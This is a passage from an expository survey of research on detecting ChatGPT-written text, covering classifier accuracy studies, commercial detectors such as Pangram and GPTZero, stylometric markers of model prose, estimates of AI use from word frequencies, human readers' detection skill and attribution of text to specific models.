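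The team tested whether the classifier relied on a few giveaway phrases. ChatGPT's answers often included "AI assistant" or "I'm sorry to hear that", and people's included "Hmm" and "Nope". The team deleted every sentence that contained such a phrase, then trained and tested a new classifier on what remained. The new classifier's F1 score was 99.79%, so it did not need those phrases. But this test doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as length.

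The classifier trained on complete answers did much worse on single sentences, with an F1 score of only 81.89%. Training on sentences instead raised this to 98.43% and still gave 99.40% on complete answers. Removing the giveaway phrases from the complete answers used for training also helped, raising the score on unedited sentences from 81.89% to 87.17%, perhaps because the classifier could no longer rely on those phrases and had to learn subtler patterns.

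Another version of the classifier took the question as input along with the answer, which raised the F1 score on sentences from 81.89% to 92.68%. This fits with the capybara problem in the previous section, where a text looked human only because the detector didn't have the request. A website such as Stack Overflow or a teacher who sets an essay question could use this method because they have both the question and the answer, but an editor with an unsolicited article doesn't have the prompt.

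Guo and colleagues got all their ChatGPT answers from plain requests. They warned that a user who told ChatGPT to imitate Shakespeare might get past the detectors.

### When ChatGPT rephrases a person's words

In *ChatGPT or Human?*, Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub (2023) tested a harder case, using restaurant reviews that were mostly only a sentence or two long. They asked ChatGPT for 395 new reviews, with requests such as "please write me a 3-lines review for a bad restaurant". They also had it rephrase 1,000 reviews by real customers. In one, it changed "a huge belly and hankering for sushi" to "a big appetite and a desire for sushi".

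Their classifier used DistilBERT, a smaller relative of RoBERTa. For comparison, they also built a perplexity detector with GPT-2.

| Reviews by ChatGPT | Classifier accuracy | Perplexity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written from a request | 98% | 84% |
| Rephrased from a customer's review | 79% | 69% |

When ChatGPT rephrased customers' reviews, the classifier caught 77% of the rephrased versions but wrongly flagged 20% of the originals. That false-positive rate would be far too high for a website that deletes whatever it flags. The rephrased reviews had an average perplexity of 47, compared with 34 for ChatGPT's own reviews and 84 for the customers'.

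The 79% figure is a little uncertain because a customer's review could be in the training set while its rephrased version was in the test set, an overlap that Mitrović and colleagues knew about and chose not to prevent. It could have helped the classifier by familiarising it with the content, or misled it by teaching it to associate that content with a human label. The rephrased reviews were probably harder to detect because they kept the customer's opinions and much of the customer's wording. Unlike reviews written from a bare request, which describe meals that nobody ate, a rephrased review may also honestly describe a real meal.

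### Why the early scores did not hold up

In *To ChatGPT, or not to ChatGPT*, Pegoraro, Kumari and colleagues (2023) tested 20 available detectors on the same set of texts. They took the questions and human answers from HC3 and collected new ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's API. They then kept about a tenth of the responses, those where the human and ChatGPT answers were most alike or least alike.

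No detector caught as many as half of ChatGPT's answers. The best was the HC3 team's own, which caught 47.3% and wrongly flagged 2.0% of human answers. ZeroGPT, a commercial website, caught 45.7%. GPTZero, a separate product, caught 27.3%, and Originality.ai caught 7.6%. DetectGPT flagged 18.1% of ChatGPT's answers and 20.0% of human answers, which is no better than guessing.

The HC3 detector had an F1 score above 99% in its developers' test, but it caught fewer than half of ChatGPT's new answers to the same questions. Part of the drop may come from the unusual selection of texts. Pegoraro and colleagues also counted any ChatGPT answer that a tool failed to classify as machine-written as a miss, which would include answers too short for the tool to judge. Even so, it's hard to explain the whole drop this way. The HC3 detector also had an advantage with the human-written answers, because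 its developers had trained it on answers from the same collection.

OpenAI released a free classifier for detecting AI-written text on January 31, 2023, after weeks of alarm in schools about cheating. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, warned that it "will be wrong sometimes" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes a language model trained on pairs of human and machine texts on the same topic. The machine texts came from many models, including some from other companies, so the classifier was not specific to ChatGPT.

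On a "challenge set" of English texts, OpenAI's classifier caught 26% of machine text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Pegoraro and colleagues measured similar rates, 31.9% and 8.2%. OpenAI had set a high threshold to protect human writers, which partly explains why the classifier missed so much machine text. But a 9% false positive rate is high, so the threshold can't be the only problem.

OpenAI also warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and did much worse outside English. It could be extremely confident and wrong on texts unlike its training examples, so a $\hat{y}$ of 0.99 does not guarantee a 99% chance of machine authorship. It also couldn't judge text with only one correct form, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

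### Commercial detectors in 2025

By 2025, the best commercial detectors were much better. Jabarian and Imas, researchers at the University of Chicago, compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai with OpenAI's old open-source RoBERTa detector, which was trained on GPT-2 output.

The 1,992 human passages all predate 2020, so ChatGPT can't have written any of them. They consist of 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set on the same subjects and at similar lengths.

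Jabarian and Imas tested each detector at its best threshold for each genre, the one with the largest gap between true and false positive rates, and also at fixed thresholds. The ranges in the table cover genres and models for the best thresholds, but only models for the fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Human text flagged, best thresholds | Machine text missed, best thresholds | Human text flagged, threshold 0.5 | Machine text missed, threshold 0.5 |
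|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2 detector) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The "best" thresholds make the detectors look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Jabarian and Imas chose them using the same texts on which they then measured the errors. A real user has to choose a threshold before knowing which texts AI wrote. The choice of threshold matters most for Originality.ai, which missed at most 4.4% of Claude Opus 4's text in any genre with the best thresholds but 37% with a threshold of 0.5.

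The RoBERTa classifier that did so badly in this test had been trained to recognise text from the much older GPT-2. At a threshold of 0.5, it labelled almost everything as machine-written, including 95% of the human passages. Its results don't show that the architecture is bad, since HC3's successful classifier also used RoBERTa.

**Policy caps.** Jabarian and Imas argue that a school or publisher should first decide what share of human texts it is willing to flag wrongly, a limit they call a policy cap. The user raises the detector's threshold until its false positive rate on a sample of human text is below the cap, then checks how much machine text it misses. Detectors can then be compared at the same cap, even though a score of 0.8 means different things on different products.

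| Detector | GPT-4.1 text missed, 0.5% cap | Claude Opus 4 text missed, 0.5% cap | GPT-4.1 text missed, 1% cap | Claude Opus 4 text missed, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Originality.ai | 7.2% | 23% | 3.6% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 0.2% | 2.9% |

GPTZero's 100% arises because it tends to give scores at the extremes. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. To get below 0.5%, a user would have to set the threshold above the highest score it gives, and it would then flag nothing. With false positives capped at 1%, it works well.

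The strictest cap on the false positive rate was 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000 wrongly flagged. A sample of 1,992 texts is too small to test this, because a single mistake gives a rate of 0.05%. Pangram made one mistake at this setting and so exceeded the cap. At a threshold of 0.5 it made none, but at the 95% confidence level its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or one in 660.

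In Jabarian and Imas's test on passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human text in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. They left out Originality.ai because it returned no score for some of these passages. Pangram caught nearly all the machine-written reviews and blog posts, but it missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44%. Those two percentages may be based on very few texts, since all the error rates for short machine-written news are multiples of one ninth.

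Jabarian and Imas also ran the machine texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten text in any genre, and Originality.ai at most 21%. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%, although it had caught nearly all of the same passages before StealthGPT rewrote them.

Half the human passages in the test came from novels published before 2000, and some of those had no full stops, which probably made the test easier. Modern models don't write like that, so a detector could recognise such passages as human without being good at judging a student's essay. News, reviews and blog posts are a fairer test, and Pangram did nearly as well on those.

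Results are less clear when nobody knows who wrote the texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI and half as human. GPTZero disagreed on 118 of them, including 108 that it labelled as human and Pangram had labelled as AI. If every article was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, one of the detectors must have been wrong each time, which is a higher error rate than either had with ordinary news in the Chicago test. But some articles may have mixed human and machine writing, in which case neither label would be quite right.

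### Newer versions in 2026

The leading products are still classifiers of the same general kind. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built on a transformer, the type of neural network that RoBERTa also uses, adapted to sort texts into classes. Pangram attributes its low error rate partly to hard negative mining, in which developers search for human texts that the detector wrongly flags and add them to the training examples. The classifier then learns from the hardest cases instead of from thousands of easy ones. Pangram also has to retrain the detector as the generators change, and it released version 3.3 after text from new OpenAI and Anthropic models had begun to pass as human.

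Pangram 4 followed on July 29, 2026. According to the company's own figures, reported in *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), it misses 0.34% of English machine text, compared with 1.99% for version 3 on the same texts. It wrongly flags 0.0041% of human documents, or about one in 24,000. These figures are for long English texts in complete sentences. The company reports that Pangram 4 misses 5.3% of machine text in Urdu and 3.2% in Persian. The company excludes texts under 50 words, code, technical manuals and writing based on templates.

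Independent tests largely support the low false positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, which the study treats as human-written. Pangram 4 flagged two of them, about one in 10,000, while a cheaper open detector flagged 1,593. But in a set of non-English examples, Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the machine-written texts, far fewer than the company's figures for Urdu and Persian would suggest. The open detector caught 36%.

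*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested the next version, Pangram 4.1, and distinguished who supplied a document's ideas from who wrote its prose. The detector caught 96.7% of documents in which AI did both, and its false positive rate on fully human documents rounds to zero. When a person wrote up an AI's ideas, it correctly classified the prose as human-written 96.0% of the time. The detector therefore appears to respond mainly to wording. This makes it useful for a publisher that bans machine-written prose, but not for a teacher who wants to know whether the student did the thinking.

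## Which words and sentence patterns mark ChatGPT's writing, and do readers notice them?

A trained classifier gives each text a score but doesn't show which features of the text produced it. Researchers who want to know count features of style they can name, such as a favourite word or a type of clause. Stylometry is the use of such counts to infer something about a text's author.

The features fall into four groups. In each invented pair below, the two sentences mean roughly the same thing, but the second has features that researchers have found more often in machine text. People write such sentences too, so one example doesn't prove who or what wrote it.

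| Feature | How researchers measure it | Plain version | Version with machine habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Compare how often people and models use each word, and how many different words they use | "The report shows how hard the work was." | "The report underscores the intricate nature of the work." |
| Parts of speech | Label every word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on, then count each kind | "I think we spent too much." | "Excessive expenditure is a significant concern." |
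| Sentence structure | Count types of clause, or sequences of word types that keep coming back | "The mayor opened the bridge and thanked the builders." | "The mayor opened the bridge, thanking the builders." |
| Tone and organisation | Count emotional words, or ask readers to describe the text | "The bus was late again, so I gave up and walked." | "Although delays can be frustrating, walking offers a healthy alternative." |

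### Early findings and a conflict over vocabulary

Dhaini and colleagues summarise the first studies of ChatGPT's language, which covered different kinds of text. In argumentative essays, ChatGPT wrote more complex sentences than learners of English but used a less varied vocabulary. Its medical texts were fluent, logical and neutral, while people's were more specific and more diverse. Its abstracts for computer science papers had more connecting words and fewer grammatical errors than scientists' own. In the HC3 collection of questions and answers, its answers were organised, formal and less emotional than people's. Its French and Chinese had much the same impersonal, instructive tone as its English.

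The study of essays found that ChatGPT's vocabulary was less varied than people's, but the study of abstracts found that ChatGPT used more unique words. Both could be right, because the first compared ChatGPT with language learners and the second with published scientists.

The choice of human writers can also affect findings on syntax. If ChatGPT averaged 20 words per sentence, learners 15 and journalists 25, ChatGPT's sentences would seem long compared with the learners' and short compared with the journalists'.

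The abstracts come from the CHEAT dataset, whose make-up may also matter. It has more ChatGPT text than human text, and a larger collection usually gives a higher count of different words unless researchers correct for its size. The abstracts that ChatGPT only polished also keep some of the scientists' own words.

Length causes a similar problem within a single text. A common measure of variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because the text has to repeat common words more. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.80. "The dog saw the cat and the cat saw the dog" has five out of eleven, a ratio of 0.45.

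*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) used this ratio to compare people's reviews of scientific papers with reviews by 12 models. People's reviews had a ratio of 0.73, and the models' ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, with GPT-5-mini the highest. People wrote 155 words on average and the models wrote 194 to 516, and the extra length alone would lower the models' ratios. But Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shortest reviews of any model and still had the lowest ratio, so length doesn't explain the whole difference.

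Human texts also differ from one another, and a single text can vary from one page to the next. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) accounts for this by measuring how much two consecutive passages of human text differ. It then measures how unusual a model's continuation is relative to that variation.

### How GPT-4o's English differs from people's

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) made a much larger comparison and matched human and machine texts more closely. The team took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, academic writing, blogs, speech and scripts. They gave six models the first passage, asked each to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the author's second passage.

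They counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe varieties of English. The table shows some of the largest differences for GPT-4o, with invented examples.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "The crowd cheered, waving flags." | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied is clear." | 2.6 times |
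| Nominalisation, a noun made from a verb or adjective | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "a warm and generous host" | 1.9 times |
| Passive that leaves out who acted | "The window was broken." | about half |

The result is a dense style with many nouns. GPT-4o used fewer passives than people did, so the passive is not a sign of AI writing, at least with this model.

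Some differences in vocabulary were far larger. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, "tapestry" at 155 times and "intricate" at 119 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. Reinhart and colleagues point out that these words are ordinary in fiction but stand out in news or academic writing. A single odd text can also produce a high ratio. Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one passage.

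HC3 and some other early studies used only plain requests, but large differences remained even when GPT-4o was given a sample of the author's writing and told to match it. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) likewise reports that prompting reduced some of the differences only marginally.

A classifier that used only Biber's features wrongly labeled 4.2% of the machine passages as human and 9.8% of the human passages as machine-written. This is strong evidence that the styles differ on average, but a teacher who relied on this classifier would wrongly suspect about one honest student in ten.

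### When a model edits a person's text

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays from language models had half as many pronouns as people's essays, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Many people also ask models to improve their own writing. Even when models were told to make only minimal edits to an essay, they cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. When people revised essays, the rate of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. By cutting words like "I" and "we", a model's light edit can remove signs that the writer is describing their own experience.

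In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) looked for such changes in 37,760 papers on language technology, about half from 2020 to 2022 and the rest from July 2023 to the end of 2024. They also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from the earlier papers, using requests that their colleagues and students said they often made.

Many of the same changes appeared in later papers and in GPT-3.5's rewrites. In both, "utilize" became more common relative to "use", and "subsequently" relative to "then". Both also had longer words, more adverbial clauses (such as "although the sample is small") and generally less varied vocabulary. Each rewrite covered the same topic as its original, so a change of topic can't explain the differences between them.

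But the later papers had more stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"), while GPT-3.5's rewrites had fewer, so not every change since 2022 comes from ChatGPT. The style features also only weakly distinguished earlier paragraphs from later ones (AUROC 0.65), partly because many of the later paragraphs probably involved no AI.

### Repeated sentence patterns

A text can repeat grammatical patterns without repeating words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences, which they call syntactic templates. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

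Their software labelled every word in a collection of texts and found the 100 most common sequences of labels, called templates. The team then counted the texts that contained at least one template. The table compares GPT-4o's summaries with human ones, using templates six words long.

| Kind of summary | Human summaries with a template | GPT-4o summaries with a template | Templates per 100 words, human | Templates per 100 words, GPT-4o |
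|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 98% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Medical evidence | 83% | 96% | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| News | 36% | 91% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Per word, GPT-4o was about as repetitive as people on films, much less repetitive on medicine and twice as repetitive on news. It looks far more repetitive in all three subjects in the first two columns, partly because longer summaries have more chances to include a template. The medical result makes sense because people write reviews of medical evidence to a formula. Shaib and colleagues don't claim that templates can identify machine text.

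### Estimating AI use from word counts

A sudden rise in a word's use across a million texts can be informative even when the word is poor evidence about a single text. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) looks for such rises in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Its method comes from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected in normal times.

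For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 in a straight line to get the share of 2024 abstracts expected to contain it, $q$. They then compared this with the actual share, $p$, in two ways:

$$\delta = p - q, \qquad r = \frac{p}{q}$$

The ratio $r$ of observed to expected frequency is useful for rare words, and the gap $\delta$ between the two frequencies is useful for common ones. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that authors used a language model on at least 5.2% of all abstracts.

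Suppose a word appears in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022. The trend predicts 13% in 2024, but the actual figure is 18%. In a year with 100,000 abstracts, 18,000 contain the word instead of the expected 13,000. If AI caused the surplus, authors used it on at least 5,000 abstracts. But nobody can tell which 5,000, and an editor who accused everyone who used the word would mostly be accusing people whose abstracts would have contained it anyway.

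The true number could be higher than 5,000, because a model can edit an abstract without adding that word. To catch more cases, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a larger set. A set of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4. They estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The two sets have no words in common, so their close agreement makes the estimate more convincing.

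New topics are unlikely to explain the surge in certain words in 2024. Almost all of those words were matters of style, and two-thirds of the style words were verbs. The words that surged during the pandemic were mostly nouns connected with the disease, such as "coronavirus".

The estimates ranged from about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia to about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting a model's unnatural words, which would hide their use of AI from this method. The lower estimates therefore don't prove that British scientists used AI less.

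### Where the habits come from and why they change

A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers usually follow this pre-training with instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Many also use preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind rated higher.

Reinhart and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3. The base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions shared many of GPT-4o's patterns. This suggests that the patterns come mainly from the training done after the base model. The same comparison wasn't possible for GPT-4o because OpenAI had not released a base version, and companies publish too little about their methods to show whether the training tasks or the raters' preferences are responsible.

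The tastes of the people who compare answers during preference training are a plausible cause of ChatGPT's style. Miletić and Falk asked 20 researchers to compare original passages with GPT-3.5's rewrites, and on average they found the rewrites clearer and more exciting. If the raters used in training have similar tastes, the training would make this style more common. Yet several of the researchers expressed negative views of AI writing in interviews afterwards.

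Shaib and colleagues, however, traced most sentence templates to pre-training. They searched a large sample of the data used to train OLMo, an open model, and found that about 75% of the model's templates were among the most common sequences in the sample, compared with 34% of other sequences from the model's output. This finding is compatible with the previous one if the model learns a pattern in pre-training and later training makes it use the pattern more often.

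A company can change a chatbot's style by changing its training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, saw this happen during their experiments. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the news and magazine articles they collected from GPT-4o. OpenAI then released o1-pro, which tended to use real people's names and used more contractions and slang.

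In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), Morteza Dehghani, a professor at the University of Southern California, says that even people who don't use language models "start writing more like LLMs". Kobak and colleagues can't separate such imitation from direct use of AI, though they expect imitation to have a much smaller and slower effect. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more similar, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

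A list of telltale words from 2024 will therefore become less reliable as newer models drop the words and more people start using them. All the studies described here were published before GPT-6.2 appeared, so their exact rates may not apply to ChatGPT now.

### Do readers notice?

Russell and colleagues found that when five experienced readers judged whether each of 300 articles was machine-written, their majority vote was wrong only once. But in *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) concluded from the ratings of 1,054 people that readers can't reliably tell machine text from human text.

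| | Russell and colleagues | Loth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Five frequent AI users, mostly editors and writers, who had passed a test | 1,054 people with varied experience |
| Texts | Whole articles, averaging 625–816 words across the experiments | News "fragments" of unreported length |
| Share by machine | 50% | About 98% |
| Models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three small open models |
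| Judgment | Human or machine, by majority vote | Individual ratings on a slider from machine to human |
| Result | One error in 300 | Average ratings near the middle for every model |

The age of the models doesn't explain the difference. Both studies used GPT-4o, and Loth and colleagues' study also used older models, which should, if anything, have been easier to recognise.

Russell and colleagues also tested four people who didn't use AI for writing. These readers did little better than guessing, catching 57% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagging about 52% of the human ones. On the same articles, the five experts individually caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. The inexperienced readers tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words and phrases models overuse.

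In Loth and colleagues' study, people who said they were more familiar with fake news were better at judging the source, with a correlation of 0.35. So even in this study, some readers probably did better than chance.

But frequent use of AI doesn't guarantee this skill. To find their experts, Russell and colleagues recruited ten people with experience of editing AI text and gave them five particularly hard articles. Five people passed, and four of those then labelled at least 54 of the first 60 articles correctly and joined the one expert from the original group. Because these four were selected for their scores on those 60 articles, the other 240 are a fairer test. The group's only mistake was on one of those 240, an article by o1-pro.

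Voting also made the group more accurate than its members. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time. If each is right only 52% of the time, the majority is right 54% of the time. One of Russell and colleagues' experts took informal language as a sign of a human writer and caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles, but the other four outvoted this reader.

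The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and originality in 24%. They also noticed when quotations all sounded alike. Human reporters, they observed, repeat "says", while models switch to "notes" or "explains". Vocabulary sometimes misled them, as when a human author had used "delve" or "crucial".

Russell and colleagues turned the experts' clues into a written guide and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it when writing articles. The majority vote of the experts still identified all 30 articles. GPT-4o, given the same guide, identified only one, although it had identified every article written by GPT-4o and Claude in the three earlier experiments. The experts were evidently relying on more than a checklist of words.

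The design of Loth and colleagues' study makes its result harder to interpret. Participants didn't know that about 98% of the texts were machine-written. Someone who expects an even mix may call half of them human, which would move the average towards the middle of the slider. If human texts also received about 2% of the 2,318 ratings, the comparison depends on roughly 46 ratings of human writing. That is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart, but probably enough to reveal skill like that of Russell and colleagues' experts.

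The published figures are also inconsistent. They give an average of 2.2 ratings per person, but the paper reports that everyone rated at least five texts.

The length of the texts and the time readers had may also explain part of the difference. A whole article gives a reader more chances than a fragment does to notice repeated names, uniform quotations or a formulaic ending. Russell and colleagues paid their readers $2 per article, asked for a written explanation for each one and gave them a week for each set of 60. In Loth and colleagues' study, accuracy declined after about 30 texts, which they attribute to fatigue.

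## Can it be shown that ChatGPT wrote a text and not another model?

The expert readers in the previous section detected articles by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, but they only had to say whether a machine had written each one. Most tools called ChatGPT detectors also check only this, so an essay by Gemini can get the same result as one by ChatGPT.

Suppose a detector correctly shows that a machine wrote a student's essay, and that 60% of the machine-written essays at the school come from ChatGPT, 25% from Gemini and 15% from other models. If the teacher knows nothing else, the chance that ChatGPT wrote this essay is 60%, the same as its share of the machine-written essays. To improve on that estimate, the teacher needs evidence that distinguishes ChatGPT's writing from other models'.

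### Telling models apart by their writing

Researchers usually treat attribution as classification with more than two classes. They give the same requests to every candidate model, label each answer with the model that wrote it, and train a classifier on the labeled answers. The softmax function turns the scores of all $K$ candidates into probabilities, and the classifier picks the one with the highest probability. Random guessing would be right one time in $K$, so 60% accuracy is poor with two candidates but good with eight.

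Before ChatGPT was released, Uchendu, Le and colleagues aimed to identify which model generated a text, as well as to detect machine writing, in *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (2020). In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues tested whether they could identify the model behind answers from chatbots in use at the time. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

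They then altered the answers to find out which features gave the models away, and trained new classifiers on the altered text.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder instead of the words | 73.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
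| One-paragraph summaries of the answers | 58.1% |

Most of the answers can still be identified after their words are shuffled. Shuffling destroys the grammar but keeps the vocabulary, so word choice alone is enough to identify them. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Accuracy stayed above 90% even after paraphrasing or translation, which replace much of the vocabulary, so the models probably also differ in what they say and how much detail they give.

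The scores for reworded text somewhat overstate how well the classifier would work in practice, because it had trained on text reworded in the same way. An investigator rarely knows which program, if any, reworded a document. Chat answers also contain clues that a user would normally delete, such as "Certainly!" at the start. The first token of an answer was enough for an accuracy of about 50%.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) removed such clues. They compared eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A classifier that combined four kinds of feature identified the model behind 81% of the untouched answers. Accuracy fell to 67% when they cut words from both ends of each answer and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation, and to 56% when a model paraphrased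 the answers first. With only 50 words of the paraphrased and stripped text, accuracy was about 22% to 27%.

The kind of request mattered even more. In one set of prompts, the classifier identified the right model for 95% of answers that argued a case or gave advice, but for only 36% of rewrites of existing texts. Rewriting leaves the model fewer choices. Attribution is therefore weak when people use ChatGPT to improve an existing draft, which is a common use.

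### When the right model is not on the list

All these accuracy figures apply only to a closed list, where one of the candidates wrote the text. The classifier's softmax probabilities add up to 1 across the candidates, so it picks one of them even if the author is a person or an unlisted model.

Sun and colleagues also tested how a classifier labels text from a model it wasn't trained on. They added a sixth model, Microsoft's Phi-4, then repeatedly trained a classifier on five of the six and gave it answers from the one left out. When that model was Grok, the classifier labelled 82.8% of its answers as ChatGPT's. It also tended to label Claude's and Gemini's answers as ChatGPT's when those models were left out. An investigator therefore can't rely on the 97.1% figure if the text might come from a model missing from the classifier's training data.

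Outside the laboratory, the list of models that could have written a text is never complete, because companies keep releasing models and anyone can retrain an open one. One remedy is to allow the answer "none of these". Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, tried this with ATLAS, a method based on word probabilities. They adapted a separate version of the open language model Qwen2.5-7B to the writing of each family of models, such as GPT or Claude. Each version scores the text, and ATLAS attributes the text to the family whose version predicts it best.

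With a simple average of log probabilities, one odd token can decide the result. Suppose the GPT version gives each of four tokens twice the probability that the Claude version does, but gives a fifth token only a thousandth as much. The five ratios multiply to 0.016, so the simple average strongly favors Claude. ATLAS instead caps each ratio at 1 and averages the results, so GPT scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.001)/5, or about 0.80, and Claude scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/5, or 0.60. On text from newer versions of the models, the cap raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

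To recognise texts from models outside the candidate families, Ko and colleagues compared the adapted versions with the original Qwen model. They assigned a text to no family if no adapted version predicted it better than the original did. With GPT, Claude and Gemini as the candidates, this rule rejected 68% of the texts by Falcon3 and 75% of those by Granite 3.0, two models with no reported training on the candidates' output. But it rejected at most 0.4% of the texts by each of seven recent Chinese models. The method assigned 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and 85% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. So the rule works fairly well for models that write unlike any of the candidates, but it fails for those an investigator is most likely to confuse with ChatGPT.

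### Why models are hard to tell apart

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and the trained models adopt its style. Sun and colleagues trained two unrelated base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling their outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also trained one copy of a third model on Llama's answers and another copy on Gemma's. A classifier told the copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time.

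Ko and colleagues found the same inheritance in six published models whose makers had reported training them on output from GPT, Claude or Gemini. ATLAS traced each model to the right teacher, assigning between 63% and 94% of its texts to that teacher's family. This could help a company that suspects a rival of copying its model, but it makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT wrote a particular text, because an imitator's text can look like ChatGPT's. Resemblance doesn't prove copying, and Ko and colleagues don't claim that DeepSeek or Kimi learned from the models they resemble.

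A model that imitates another can still be recognised if the investigator has samples of its writing. Modarres and colleagues used a classifier to distinguish three smaller models from the larger models that had taught them, with accuracies of 75%, 78% and 99.6%. However, it is difficult to know which imitators to collect samples from.

Models from one company are also hard to separate. Sun and colleagues reached 59.8% accuracy among four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing gives 25%. Modarres and colleagues reached 61% to 72% on pairs of Llama models, where guessing gives 50%. But they cite *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of models trained under controlled conditions, as evidence that models can become distinguishable when only their random starting weights or the order of their training data differ.

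New model versions cause a larger problem. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on text from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and older models from the Mistral and Llama families. They tested it on later releases, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. ATLAS only had to name the model family, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
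| Same versions and kinds of writing as in training | 99.7% | 99.6% |
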